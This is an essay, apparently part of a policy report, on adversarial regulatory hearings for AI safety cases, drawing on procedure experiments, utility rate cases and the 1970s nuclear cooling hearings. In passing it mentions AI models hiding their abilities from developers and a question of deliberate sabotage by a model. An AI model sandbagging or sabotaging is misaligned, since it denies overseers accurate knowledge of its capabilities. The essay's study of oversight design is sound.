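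Often neither side can prove its point. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, argues that an adversarial procedure has its advantage in these cases, because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof on the party that should find it easier to prove its case.

Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If it is safe, the developer can prove this 90% of the time. If it is unsafe, an opponent with less access can prove this only 30% of the time. Each side stays silent about evidence that would help the other. Neither side then proves anything in 10% of the safe cases and 70% of the unsafe ones, so when the regulator hears no proof, the model is unsafe seven times out of eight. If the regulator rules against the developer in these cases, it makes the wrong decision in 5% of all cases. If it puts the burden of proof on the opponent instead, and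 so rules for the developer, it is wrong in 35% of all cases.

A neutral investigator with a 60% chance of discovering the truth, midway between the two parties' chances, would have to guess the rest of the time and would be wrong in 20% of all cases. Shin finds the adversarial procedure strictly better even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. In this example, the advantage comes from the gap between the parties' chances. If both had a 60% chance, the regulator could infer nothing from silence and would also be wrong 20% of the time.

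### Laboratory experiments on accuracy

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began testing adversarial procedure in the early 1970s. In one experiment, reported in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), 104 first-year law students acted as attorneys in a case about whether a stabbing in a tavern was justified self-defense. The students used points to buy facts, each requiring more points than the last, and then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Half were told to win for their client and believed that their pay partly depended on the verdict. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision.

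The researchers controlled what share of the facts favored each side. When only 25% favored the client, the advocates bought about 25 to 28 facts on average, compared with 19 to 22 for the neutral attorneys. When the facts were balanced or favored the client, the two groups did not reliably differ. Pairs of opposing advocates did not give the judge more distinct facts than other pairs, but they changed the balance of what the judge heard.

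| Attorneys | Facts they discovered | Facts the judge heard |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two neutral | 25–75 | about 25–75 |
| One advocate, one neutral | 50–50 | 60–40 for the advocate |
| One advocate, one neutral | 25–75 against the advocate | about 33–67 |
| One advocate, one neutral | 75–25 for the advocate | 88–12 |
| Two advocates | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two advocates | 25–75 | about 36–64 |

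A developer that presents its safety case to a neutral reviewer is in roughly the same position as the lone advocate, whose side always looked better to the judge than the discovered facts warranted. Adding an opposing advocate removed this bias when the evidence was balanced, but made the weaker side look stronger than it was when the evidence was lopsided. Lind and colleagues point out that favoring the weaker side can be useful if the discovered facts are an unrepresentative sample. If a developer's results are mostly favorable because it chose easy tests, a hearing that gives the other side extra weight may bring the regulator closer to the truth. If the safety case is sound, the same bias makes it look weaker than it is.

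In *Book Review* (1977), Diamond and Zeisel assessed the book in which Thibaut and Walker collected this research. They doubted that the extra effort would carry over to real lawyers. Each student had a single case, whereas a lawyer with many might settle the weak ones and work on the others. An intervenor group funded to examine several models might do the same. Diamond and Zeisel also objected that students are not typical citizens and that the "inquisitorial" versions in the experiments were sometimes parodies. In real European courts, lawyers oppose each other and can ask questions after the judge has finished.

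Another experiment by Thibaut and Walker's team tested the effect of prejudice on verdicts. Participants heard 50 short facts about a case, 25 for each side, from either one presenter or two opposing ones. Some had first read about similar cases in which the conduct was mostly unlawful. This reading affected their verdicts more when one person presented all the facts. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people are on guard against an obvious partisan and less critical of someone who appears balanced. A regulator could have a similar prejudice in a developer's favor after seeing the developer's last five models cause no trouble.

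Michael Block and colleagues published a more direct test of accuracy in 2000. In the adversarial procedure, two parties developed and presented the facts while the referee stayed passive. In the inquisitorial procedure, the referee did the questioning and treated the parties as interested witnesses. One party, "Mr. Wrong", deserved to lose and held a fact that would discredit him. When only Mr. Wrong knew this fact, the inquisitorial procedure was more accurate. The adversarial procedure was more accurate when his opponent, "Mr. Right", had a clue about the fact and so knew enough to ask the right question.

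Some of the same data also test Shin's theory. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, looked at the cases in which the decisive fact never came out. Contrary to Shin's prediction, inquisitorial referees decided these cases more accurately than adversarial referees, who tended to divide the disputed amount equally. Equal division may be acceptable for electricity rates, but it is a poor way to decide whether a model is safe.

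### Laboratory experiments on fairness

The evidence that people like adversarial procedures is more consistent. In *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution*, researchers led 111 male undergraduates to believe they were charged with something they knew they hadn't done. The students thought the adversarial procedure was fairer and that its verdicts were fairer, more accurate and less biased. In *Reactions to Procedural Models for Adjudicative Conflict Resolution*, 178 people in the United States, Britain, France and West Germany generally preferred the more adversarial models, so the preference is not limited to people who grew up with such courts.

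Latour (1978), *Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction*, compared four procedures, from a single neutral investigator to an attorney chosen by the defendant, to try to find out which features people liked. In Diamond and Zeisel's account of this research, participants became more satisfied with each added feature: a second attorney, attorneys who took their client's side, and a choice of attorney. Observers became more satisfied only when the second attorney was added. If this applies to AI, just seeing someone on the other side may reassure the public, however little that person finds. A hearing could then make a weak safety case more credible without making the model safer.

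Thibaut and Walker themselves recommended adversarial procedure only for some disputes. In a 1978 theory, they argued that it suits conflicts over how to divide something fairly, and that a neutral decision-maker should control the process when the aim is to discover a fact. *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* (Sevier, 2020) reports three experiments in which people's sense of legitimacy also depended on the type of dispute. They saw adversarial decisions as more legitimate for disputes high in "relationality", which is roughly how much a dispute concerns the relationship between the parties, and inquisitorial decisions as more legitimate for disputes low in it. Whether a model can help make a weapon is a question of fact, so an inquisitorial procedure may suit it better under both theories. How much risk the public should accept is closer to a conflict over fair division.

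### Selection, exaggeration and performance

In the tavern experiment, advocates working for a client passed on almost nothing that would hurt that client. This need not mislead a judge if both sides do it equally well. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a judge who relies on the most favorable evidence from each side with an investigator who averages the evidence. The parties usually know more, but the investigator is neutral, and the paper finds that neither procedure is always better.

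Suppose a developer and an intervenor each run tests and submit only the result that most favors their side, and the regulator takes the midpoint. If they run about the same number of tests, their exaggerations may roughly cancel. If the developer runs 200 and the intervenor can afford only five, the developer will probably have a much more extreme result, and the midpoint will favor it. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that adversarial procedure in criminal trials can reach a given level of justice at a lower social cost, but that each side's wealth limits its investigation, which can lead to large inequalities. Funding the poorer side could reduce the imbalance, but both sides may then spend more just to outdo each other.

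Advocates may also present worthless evidence as if it were good. *Dueling Experts Evidence Production and Imperfect Verification* mathematically models a dispute in which the judge sometimes mistakes good evidence for bad, or bad for good. Each expert presents good evidence if it supports their side and otherwise fabricates evidence, so the experts always contradict each other. One of them always presents the available good evidence, but the judge may not recognize it.

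Cross-examination is supposed to help opposing parties find out more. Critics reply that it rewards skillful performance, and an American judge, Marvin Frankel, complained that lawyers use tricks "to make a truthful witness look like a liar". Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, worked out when the critics would be right. In their model, a party with the burden of proof presents favorable evidence and may be withholding unfavorable evidence. The opponent can search for any withheld evidence, or question the party in a way that suggests it is hiding something.

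In one numerical example, the judge decides correctly 76.8% of the time without cross-examination and 73.7% of the time with it. An honest party fails the questioning 44% of the time. The opponent also searches less, because it can use questioning as a substitute for evidence, and its chance of finding evidence falls from about 50% to 31%. The party with the burden of proof searches a little less too, because it is less likely to win.

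Most of the damage disappears if the party's own lawyer can ask follow-up questions (redirect examination). An honest party then fails only about 5% of the time, and the judge is right 77.4% of the time, slightly more often than with no questioning at all. In another version of the example, where it is easier to make an honest party look dishonest, the judge is right 76.0% of the time even with redirect, slightly less often than with no questioning. The model gives the same outcome if the judge asks the questions, provided the judge can ask equally good ones. These figures are calculated, not observed in real trials, but they suggest that a developer's witnesses should have a proper chance to answer. Rate cases already do something similar by letting the company file the last round of testimony.

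### Can a non-expert tell who is right?

A judge who can't follow the argument may get little from either side. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth*, tested this with mathematics problems, which have known answers. Participants had 60 seconds to choose between two answers. They gained 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. Before they chose, two "experts" who had seen the solution each recommended an answer. One expert benefited if the participants got it right and the other if they got it wrong, but the participants did not know which was which.

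Participants still did better with the experts than a control group did without them. The improvement came from cases where both experts told the truth, and participants seem to have trusted the experts when they agreed. Participants' decisions improved further when the experts faced a penalty for lying or a chance that someone would verify their statements, and small penalties were sometimes as effective as large ones. Letting the experts exchange reasons also helped, though it did not make them more honest.

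In a second paper, *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) compared participants with higher and lower scores on a standard mathematics test. With only competing experts, the lower scorers still did worse. Adding penalties, verification or an exchange of reasons closed this gap. These additions did less to close the gap between easy and difficult problems, and with the exchange of reasons participants still did significantly worse on the difficult ones. A presiding officer with no technical training could probably learn from two experts arguing about whether a survey was biased. It would be riskier to have the same officer decide whether a model can hide its abilities from its developer, which even the developer may not know.

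### Expert panels and mixed procedures

One remedy is to have experts decide. In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what became known as the "science court", and a US presidential advisory group developed the idea in 1976. Scientists on each side of a technical dispute would present their case and cross-examine each other. A panel of scientists from neighboring fields, with no stake in the result, would then rule on the facts and leave the policy decision to politicians. The government never set up a permanent science court. In 1977 Minnesota's governor, Rudy Perpich, suggested one for a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the parties could not agree on the terms.

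Critics of the science court doubted that anyone could separate facts from values neatly. Safety cases have the same problem, because a panel could rule on how often a model gave dangerous answers, but how many tests are enough depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. The US Food and Drug Administration tried something close to a science court in 1980, when a board of three outside scientists held a hearing on the sweetener aspartame. The board, which could only advise the agency, recommended withholding approval until there was more research on brain tumors. The agency's commissioner disagreed and approved aspartame in 1981.

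Courts can also question opposing experts together, a practice that Australian courts and tribunals helped to develop. *Expert Evidence*, the psychologist Margaret Kovera's summary of her research, describes a procedure in which the judge first records the points on which the experts agree. The experts then testify together about the rest, question each other, and answer further questions from the judge and the lawyers. Kovera's team has collected data on whether this makes experts less loyal to the side that hired them and improves jurors' decisions, but describes the analysis as ongoing. The procedure could help in a hearing on a safety case. DeepMind's experts and its outside reviewers could agree on how much damage the CrowdStrike update did, and spend the hearing on whether an accident is good evidence about deliberate sabotage.

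In adversarial collaboration, researchers with conflicting theories design a study together to test their predictions. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, note that it promises to break deadlocked debates and that many are enthusiastic about it in principle. A developer and an intervenor could agree on a new test, and on what each result would mean, before anyone runs it. This would be most useful when they disagree about something a test can measure.

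A hearing can use these methods and still have opponents. Diamond and Zeisel thought the best procedure might lie between the two extremes, and one experiment they reviewed found that people considered an adversarial hearing equally just whether the judge was active or passive. A board with technical members could therefore ask its own questions after the intervenors ask theirs, probably without making the hearing seem less fair.

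### How well the theory fits a safety case

Much of a safety case consists of facts that someone can check, such as test logs and survey answers. The missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey was one such fact, and an opponent would have had good reason to publicize it. The final risk rating is harder to check, because two experts can disagree for years about the chance of a catastrophe without either being shown to be wrong. Vaccari (2023) notes that when information is not fully verifiable, people can often misreport it at a reasonable cost. Opponents should therefore be better at finding false or missing facts than at establishing how likely a catastrophe is.

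The parties' interests also might not lead them to challenge every important safety claim. In a rate case, a consumer group gains from almost every dollar it can cut from the utility's request. In an AI hearing, a union might care mostly about jobs and a rival developer about delay, and neither would necessarily examine the evidence on biological weapons. A regulator might have to admit several intervenors or assign someone to argue against each important claim.

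The most obvious weakness is intervenors' limited access. The developer controls the unreleased model and nearly all the internal evidence, so without discovery an intervenor would often have no clue what to look for. When Mr. Right had no clue in Block's experiment, the neutral referee did better. An intervenor might get a clue from testing released models or from a former employee, but it would usually need the developer's documents to follow it up.

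However, discovery may lead a developer to run fewer tests, because it expects its opponents to see every bad result. That would leave them less evidence to find. A partial answer follows from Shin's argument about the burden of proof. If the regulator lists the tests it expects and treats a missing one as a reason to refuse approval, the developer can't benefit from staying ignorant. But this works only for dangers the regulator has already thought of.

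The case for paying opponents is weaker if a regulator can pay for good objections directly. The regulator could perhaps pay neutral reviewers such as METR for each valid defeater, much as software companies pay people who report security flaws. But the developer would dispute many of these defeaters, and the regulator would still need a fair way to decide which are valid.

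## Do funded intervenors change the outcome of utility cases?

Public consumer advocates probably reduce what utilities can earn, though by less than the advocates tend to claim. The evidence is much weaker for private groups funded to take part in particular cases. Most of it is savings estimates, some of which count the same dollars several times.

### The study of 1,349 rate reviews

The largest study is *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy in the electric utility sector* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013, *Public Choice*), which covers 1,349 major rate reviews of 186 American electric utilities between 1980 and 2007. Sixteen states already had a consumer advocate in 1980, 17 created one in 1980 or later, and the rest had none.

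The study's main outcome was the allowed return on equity, which is the yearly profit a commission builds into rates, expressed as a percentage of the shareholders' investment. If shareholders have $1 billion in a utility and the commission allows 10%, rates should bring in about $100 million in profit. Commissions have a lot of discretion in setting this return because neither statutes nor court decisions prescribe a method. The average allowed return in the study was 13.5%.

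Commissions in states with an advocate allowed returns on equity 0.45 percentage points lower, other things being equal. The average utility in 2007 had $1.75 billion in equity, so the difference was worth about $7.9 million a year, or 3.7% of its operating income. An advocate's office typically cost $1 million to $2 million a year in 2009, so the reduction at one average utility would be several times that cost. Spread across all customers, the reduction would lower a household's bill by only about $6 a year.

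Households seem to have gained more from the way commissions divided costs among customers. In states with advocates, residential rates were lower relative to business rates. Fremeth and colleagues estimate that this saved a typical household $42 a year, mostly at the expense of commercial and industrial customers. They urge caution about this estimate because data on rates began only in 1990 and just three states created an advocate after that.

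### Could something else explain the lower returns?

A state whose voters care a lot about electricity prices might both create an advocate and appoint tough commissioners. If so, returns would be lower in states with advocates even if the advocates achieved nothing. Fremeth and colleagues tried to account for this in three steps.

First, they compared each state with itself over time, which removes the effect of anything permanent about the state. The estimate therefore depends on the states that created an advocate during the study period.

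Second, they corrected for the fact that utilities mostly choose when to have a rate review. If an advocate deters utilities with weak cases from seeking a review, the remaining cases will be stronger and the commission will allow higher returns in them, making the advocate look less effective than it is. The researchers therefore estimated how likely each utility was to have a review in each year, partly from changes in fuel prices and interest rates since its last one. Adjusting the comparison of returns for this likelihood raised the advocate's estimated effect from 0.33 to 0.45 percentage points.

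The third step addressed political changes within a state. The researchers needed an "instrument", something that makes a state more likely to have an advocate but affects utility returns in no other way. They chose state ombudsman offices, which investigate complaints about government agencies and do not take part in rate cases. With this instrument, the estimated effect rose to 0.83 points, and the researchers concluded that 0.45 might be conservative.

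The instrument may not isolate the advocate's effect. Fremeth and colleagues expect states with ombudsmen to have more advocates because both reflect a pro-consumer mood. But the same mood could lead a governor to appoint commissioners who favor lower returns, whether or not the state has an advocate. The estimated effect of the advocate would then include some of the commissioners' effect, so the jump to 0.83 is not very reassuring. Politics can have a large effect on returns. In the same analysis, commissions with elected members allowed returns about 2.6 points lower than commissions with appointed ones, a difference several times larger than the advocate's effect.

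Another problem is that 12 of the 17 states that created an advocate during the study period did so between 1981 and 1984, just before allowed returns began to fall across the country in the mid-1980s. A state that created its advocate in 1983 therefore has a few years of very high returns before the change and more than two decades of mostly lower returns after it. The researchers controlled for the interest rate on ten-year government bonds, which should remove much of this decline. But their published results list controls for each state and not for each year, so the estimate could still include part of any nationwide decline that interest rates don't explain.

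The study also recorded only whether an advocate's office existed, not whether it took part in a given case or what it argued there. The study acknowledges this and suggests that future research measure participation case by case. Advocates probably do lower returns, since they have a plausible way to do so, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

### The Commonwealth Edison case

An Illinois case shows how an intervenor can influence a commission's decision. In 2006 Commonwealth Edison wanted an extra $337 million a year and a return on equity of 11.0%. The Citizens Utility Board hired an independent expert, who used a different valuation method and testified that the return should be substantially lower. The commission's staff recommended 10.19%. The commission commented on the value of the board's approach and allowed 10.045%, although it did not adopt the board's exact figure.

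The staff's recommendation is a rough guide to what the commission would have done without the board. Only 0.145 points of the cut, about 15%, went beyond that recommendation. The effect of the board's testimony could be larger if it also influenced the staff, or smaller if the commission would have gone below the staff's 10.19% anyway. Even 0.145 points would be worth about $2.5 million a year at the average utility in the study, probably far more than the experts cost.

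The board also challenged many of the company's operating, maintenance and depreciation expenses. The commission accepted some of these arguments and rejected others.

An American commission has to respond to such testimony by explaining why one position is more reasonable than another on the evidence, and a court can overturn a decision that it finds arbitrary. Fremeth and colleagues warn that the American results may not hold in Britain, where consumer bodies also have money and procedural rights but regulators have a much weaker duty to address their claims in the final decision. An AI regulator that let intervenors file testimony but did not have to answer it might get little benefit from them.

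### Michigan's savings estimates

Michigan has a fund, paid for by utilities, that gives grants to groups representing residential customers. *Powering Participation* (Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Environmental Defense Fund and the energy organization Gridworks, presents the fund as a success. In 2024 the fund's board awarded $2,135,371 to five organizations, which took part in 15 cases.

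The board also estimated the savings from 12 grants that closed in 2024, some of them for cases that began the year before. The grants totaled about $821,000 and the estimated savings about $598 million, a return of more than 700 to one.

The total counts some amounts twice. The board credited the Michigan Environmental Council and the Citizens Utility Board of Michigan with $124 million each for the same Consumers Energy case, and with $19.6 million each for the same DTE Electric case. The two groups sponsored testimony together in the DTE case, along with two other organizations, according to CUB of Michigan's *Testimony in DTE rate case shows that historic rate hike is not justified*. Counting each case once reduces the total to about $454 million.

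The remaining estimates are also doubtful, as three of the cases show.

| Case | Company's first request | Approved | Savings the board credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers Energy, electric | $216 million | $92 million | $124 million to each of two groups |
| DTE Gas | $266 million | $113.8 million | $152 million to one group |
| Consumers Energy, gas | $136 million | $35 million | $5.9 million to one group |

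In the Consumers Energy electric case, the state attorney general claimed to have helped save customers about $124 million, the entire difference between the company's first request and the final order (*Attorney General Nessel Helps Save Consumers Energy Electric Customers Approximately $124 million*, 2024). The attorney general had argued for an increase of only about $57 million. But the company had itself lowered its request to $170.8 million during the case, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves $92M rate increase for Consumers Energy electric customers* (2024). The commission's announcement lists 25 intervenors, including Walmart and the supermarket chain Kroger, and the commission's staff also took part. Any of them might have persuaded the company to ask for less, or its expected costs might have changed.

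Consumers Energy's own summary, *Electric Rate Case U-21389* (2024), breaks down the remaining $77 million. About $27 million came from the return on equity, which the commission set at 9.9% instead of 10.25%, and $21 million came from the assumed mix of debt and shareholders' money. The rest was mostly investment and operating costs. A careful estimate would require checking who argued for each item and whether staff recommended the same thing.

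The DTE Gas figure may also be too high. The company requested $266 million, but customers were already paying $106 million of that through a surcharge, so it was seeking a net increase of $160 million, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves 2.28% average increase in bills for customers of DTE Gas* (2024). The announcement is unclear about whether the approved $113.8 million includes the surcharge. If it doesn't, the real cut was about $46 million, rather than the $152 million that the board credited to Soulardarity, one of 18 intervenors.

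The attorney general claimed about $153 million in savings from the same case in *AG Nessel Helps Save DTE Gas Customers More Than $150 Million* (2024). Her office had argued for an increase of no more than $112.2 million, very close to what the commission approved. The similar totals do not mean that the commission accepted her whole argument, because it allowed a lower return on equity than her office had proposed and so must have been more generous on something else. Her office's influence is easier to see in a smaller item, where the commission adopted its recommendation that customers should not pay for DTE's private jet travel.

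The board seems to have used a different method for the Consumers Energy gas case, though neither method measures what a group contributed. The Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves settlement agreements for new gas rates for Consumers Energy Co.* (2024) reports that the parties settled the case for $35 million, a reduction of about $101 million. The board credited the Citizens Utility Board of Michigan with $5,941,176, one seventeenth of that reduction, perhaps because it divided the savings equally among 17 parties. An equal split in the electric case, among 25 intervenors and the staff, would have credited each with about $4.8 million instead of $124 million.

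All these estimates also start from the company's opening request, which may be inflated. The right baseline is what the commission would have decided without the intervenor, but nobody can observe that directly.

The Utility Consumer Participation Board acknowledged some of these difficulties in its *Utility Consumer Representation Fund Annual Report 2020*, warning that several parties may report the same outcome, in whole or in part, and that there was no standard way to report or validate results. The same report contains one of the more convincing examples of an intervenor changing an outcome. The Michigan Environmental Council objected to $1.4 million that DTE Electric had spent on a new gas pipeline in its first two months of service. The judge summarily rejected the argument, but the commission agreed that DTE had not supported some of the costs and disallowed $137,250. The council's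 grant for the case was $28,940, so the return was about five to one. This is far less than 700 to one, but the disallowance can be tied to a specific objection, which the judge would have rejected and the commission accepted in part.

### Settlements

Many rate cases end in a settlement, which makes the effect of testimony even harder to trace. The economist Stephen Littlechild studied Florida regulatory decisions from 1972 to 2002 and found that consumer advocates had been instrumental in innovations such as negotiated settlements, according to *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016), a policy brief from Ivey, a Canadian business school. In New Jersey, the public advocate took part in all 24 major electricity rate cases between 1990 and the time of the brief, and 17 ended in a settlement.

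Westbrook and colleagues write that expert testimony from the Citizens Utility Board of Michigan led to the Consumers Energy gas settlement. That may be true, but a company can settle for many reasons, including the staff's position, the cost of continuing and the risk of a worse result. Unlike a commission ruling on a disputed issue, a company that accepts a lower figure in negotiations does not have to explain why.

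Settlements can also give intervenors concessions besides a smaller rate increase. In a 2020 case, Indiana Michigan Power reduced its request from $58.5 million to $36.4 million, agreed to better terms for households with their own solar panels or other generation, and agreed not to raise rates again until 2023. One of the funded groups estimated that its own efforts had saved residential customers $2 million a year, rather than claiming credit for the whole $22.1 million reduction.

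A developer and an intervenor could likewise agree on an extra test, a narrower release or closer monitoring. But a bad settlement would put many people at risk who had no representative in the negotiations. If an AI regulator allowed settlements at all, it would need to examine the safety case itself before approving a settlement.

### Public advocates, private groups and the threat of a challenge

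The study by Fremeth and colleagues is about standing public advocates, which are offices with permanent staff, a legal right to the company's filings, and the power to appeal to the courts. They can follow a utility from one case to the next and learn where its forecasts tend to be wrong. A private group with a grant for one case may not have the same effect. An early comparison of 12 states by the political scientist William Gormley, which Ivey summarizes, suggested that public advocates were more effective in hearings than grassroots citizen groups.

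The distinction between public advocates and consumer groups is not always clear. Fremeth and colleagues count the Citizens Utility Board as Illinois's public advocate because a statute established it, but it is also a consumer group that runs its own campaigns.

Ontario is a better place to study private groups because it had no public advocate when Ivey published its brief. Its energy regulator reimburses intervenors instead, and awarded them $5.25 million in the year to March 2015. A coalition representing schools received the most, about $933,000, while groups representing residential customers received less than half of the total. One consumer organization claimed that intervenors reduced rates by 3.8% on average. Utilities replied that some intervenors raised immaterial points, repeated the arguments of the regulator's staff, or might not represent the people they claimed to. Ivey considers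 advocates' savings claims difficult to verify without a clear idea of what would have happened otherwise, and the same applies to the 3.8% figure.

The interview evidence is also mixed. Westbrook and colleagues consulted more than 64 advocates and regulators and found near-universal support for paying intervenors. But most of these people run such programs, use them or work closely with them, and the Environmental Defense Fund itself helps community witnesses take part in utility cases. Some respondents described intervenors who duplicated each other's work, came badly prepared or occasionally joined only for the money. Others had seen intervenors give the commission information it would not otherwise have had, such as local knowledge in wildfire cases.

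A utility may also behave differently because it expects a challenge. In Fremeth and colleagues' data, about 28% of utilities had a rate review in an average year, and having an advocate in the state reduced the chance of a review by 14 percentage points. The reduction was 23 points for utilities with an unusually large share of their state's market. This fits the idea that advocates with small budgets concentrate on big companies, and that those companies expect them to.

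The hopeful explanation is that utilities control their costs better when they expect someone to question their spending, and so need fewer rate increases. But a utility might also wait until it has a stronger case. It might even avoid a review to keep a generous return set before interest rates fell, which would be bad for customers. The study did not measure how well managers controlled costs, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

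Advocates rarely manage to force a review, but New Jersey's advocate has the legal power to do so. In 2011 it argued that Jersey Central Power & Light was earning a return 3.9 percentage points above what it was allowed. The state regulator eventually cut the company's allowed revenues by 20%.

States that have closed their public advocates' offices should provide more evidence about the advocates' effect. Fremeth and colleagues knew of no such closures, but Ivey later listed Georgia, New York and Wisconsin. If advocates lower returns, returns in those states should have risen after the closures relative to the rest of the country.

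### From lower rates to safer decisions

A lower return on equity moves money from shareholders to customers, and lower residential rates move it from businesses to households. Neither change shows that the commission's decision became more accurate. A return of 10.045% is not more accurate than 10.19% just because it is lower, and a utility may struggle to raise money for repairs if returns are too low. An opponent who always argues in the same direction can move a regulator that way whether or not the company was wrong. Intervenors in an AI hearing might make the regulator more cautious, but we can't learn from the utility studies how often that caution would be justified.

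A Michigan planning case from 2020 is closer to testing a safety case. DTE Electric had concluded that running its Belle River coal plant until 2029 or 2030 would be cheaper than closing it in 2025 or 2026. The Michigan Environmental Council and its partners challenged the company's assumptions about capital spending, energy efficiency and the cost of wind and solar power. The commission found the analysis inadequate and ordered DTE to provide a better one in its next plan that also considered an even earlier closing date. In safety-case terms, the intervenors found defeaters and the company had to repair its argument. The case shows that intervenors can expose weak assumptions in a technical forecast. Showing that the new forecast was better would require comparing it with actual costs later.

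Researchers could use Michigan's utility cases to test whether intervenors make forecasts more accurate. The state holds one case to approve a utility's forecast of its fuel and power costs, and a later one to compare the forecast with the actual costs. If intervenors improve accuracy, the forecasts they challenge should have smaller errors than those nobody challenges. Researchers would have to compare cases of similar difficulty, because utilities expect more opposition in difficult ones. Such a study would be more relevant to AI safety hearings than another estimate of dollars saved.

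Savings estimates also leave out the value of finding nothing wrong. In two small Michigan cases from 2020, the Citizens Utility Board of Michigan, the only group representing residential customers, reviewed the utilities' answers in discovery and found no issue worth pursuing. The board's report gives no savings for either case. But a regulator would have good reason to trust a safety case more if a competent opponent had full access to the developer's evidence and found no serious defeater. A funding scheme that paid only for successful objections would discourage intervenors from reporting that they had found none.

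The drop in rate reviews suggests that AI developers might try to avoid hearings, for example by describing a new model as a minor update or using it only inside the company. They might then escape scrutiny when their safety cases were weakest. To prevent this, the regulator could require hearings at fixed times or when a model reaches a certain level of ability. Wisconsin similarly requires its utilities to file for a rate review every two years.

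## What happened when nuclear safety claims were cross-examined?

Utility cases are mostly about money, whereas opponents in nuclear cases have challenged companies and governments over the risk of a rare catastrophe, which is much closer to the subject of an AI safety case. The opponents got experts to admit that parts of the official safety argument had little support, and one hearing ended in stricter limits that lasted for decades. But they rarely won a ruling that changed a plant's design, and the plants they opposed took longer to license.

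### The emergency cooling hearings

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency core cooling system has to pump in more water before the fuel overheats. The fuel sits in thin metal tubes, called cladding, that react with steam and become brittle when they get very hot. If the tubes shatter, it may become impossible to cool the core. In the early 1970s nobody had tested an emergency cooling system in a full-scale accident, so the claim that it would work depended on computer models and smaller experiments.

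The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed American reactors, and Congress had also made it responsible for promoting nuclear power (Walker, *Containing the Atom*, 1992). In June 1971 the AEC adopted interim criteria for emergency cooling without a hearing. The criteria allowed a calculated cladding temperature of up to 2,300°F. The Union of Concerned Scientists published a critique, and opponents of individual plants began to use it. In one licensing case, an AEC transcript records the opponents' lawyer bringing in Daniel Ford, who co-wrote the critique, to help him cross-examine witnesses. That November the AEC announced a single national hearing on the criteria.

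The hearing ran from January 1972 to July 1973. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the participants: the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, 18 utilities, and the Consolidated National Intervenors, an alliance of 60 citizens' groups that relied on the Union of Concerned Scientists for technical work. The hearing board consisted of AEC employees.

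The opponents had no formal right to discovery, but participants received well over 50,000 pages of documents, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973). These included privileged internal memos, early drafts, comments from the staff's consultants, and more than 100 pages of notes on conversations with those consultants. The opponents questioned other parties' witnesses on over 50 of the first 122 hearing days. The staff also put on record the views of two colleagues who largely disagreed with its original position, and presented 12 witnesses from two outside laboratories, some of whom at first disagreed with it on technical points. The staff wrote this account to defend the fairness of the hearing, but few companies or regulators have opened their files so widely.

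The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that reviewed every reactor application, had told the AEC's chairman in *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972) that the public should receive its advice only as written reports representing a consensus. The AEC excused the committee's members from testifying but let the opponents send written questions. The opponents sent 86, and the hearing board allowed 15 of them, plus three more with limits or conditions. The committee answered 17 under oath (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 1972).

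The first question was whether a major set of experiments demonstrated that emergency cooling worked in pressurized water reactors, the most common type, and the committee concluded that they did not. The experiments had measured how heat moved from the fuel to the water, and only during one stage of the accident. The data were good enough for building interim models but did not show that the whole system would work. An AI capability test has the same kind of defeater if it is run without the tools that customers will have.

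The committee also denied that the approved models always overestimated the temperature, and said nobody had meaningfully measured their margin of safety. When the opponents asked which parts of the models were not yet proven to err on the safe side, the committee listed 13. One was the flow of coolant through the hottest part of the core, which the models set at 80% of the average. The committee agreed that this figure was "arbitrary" and wrote that the true flow might be higher or lower.

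None of this changed its overall view that existing reactors could run without undue risk. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports ended similarly.

### What the hearing changed

In April 1973 the AEC's staff proposed a stricter rule, and in December the AEC announced new requirements. These lowered the maximum cladding temperature to 2,200°F and added a limit on how far the cladding could oxidize. The staff's proposal also required the models to account for cladding that swells and bursts, and replaced the 80% assumption with a more realistic calculation. It gave the operators of existing plants four months to redo their calculations and, if necessary, change how they ran the plants.

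These limits restrict some reactors' power output, according to a later paper from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. By 2002 Westinghouse, one of the manufacturers at the hearing, was defending the lower temperature limit against a critic who wanted to revise the rules. In the company's view, the limit prevents runaway oxidation (NRC, 2005).

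It is hard to know how much of the change the opponents caused. The staff attributed the new limits to experiments on brittle cladding, and the interim criteria had already anticipated a limit on oxidation. The staff had also signaled its main changes in testimony filed in October 1972, the same month the advisory committee answered the opponents' questions, so those answers may not have prompted the changes. The AEC's own staff and contractors already held many of the doubts. Because the hearing made those doubts public, the AEC probably found it harder to leave the interim criteria as they were.

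The opponents complained most bitterly that the AEC and the board excluded questions about what might cause a loss of coolant and how likely one was. The staff replied that the rule assumed the accident had already happened and concerned only whether the cooling system would control it, so other questions belonged elsewhere. Limiting the scope was a reasonable way to keep an enormous hearing manageable, but it meant that the hearing tested only part of the safety argument.

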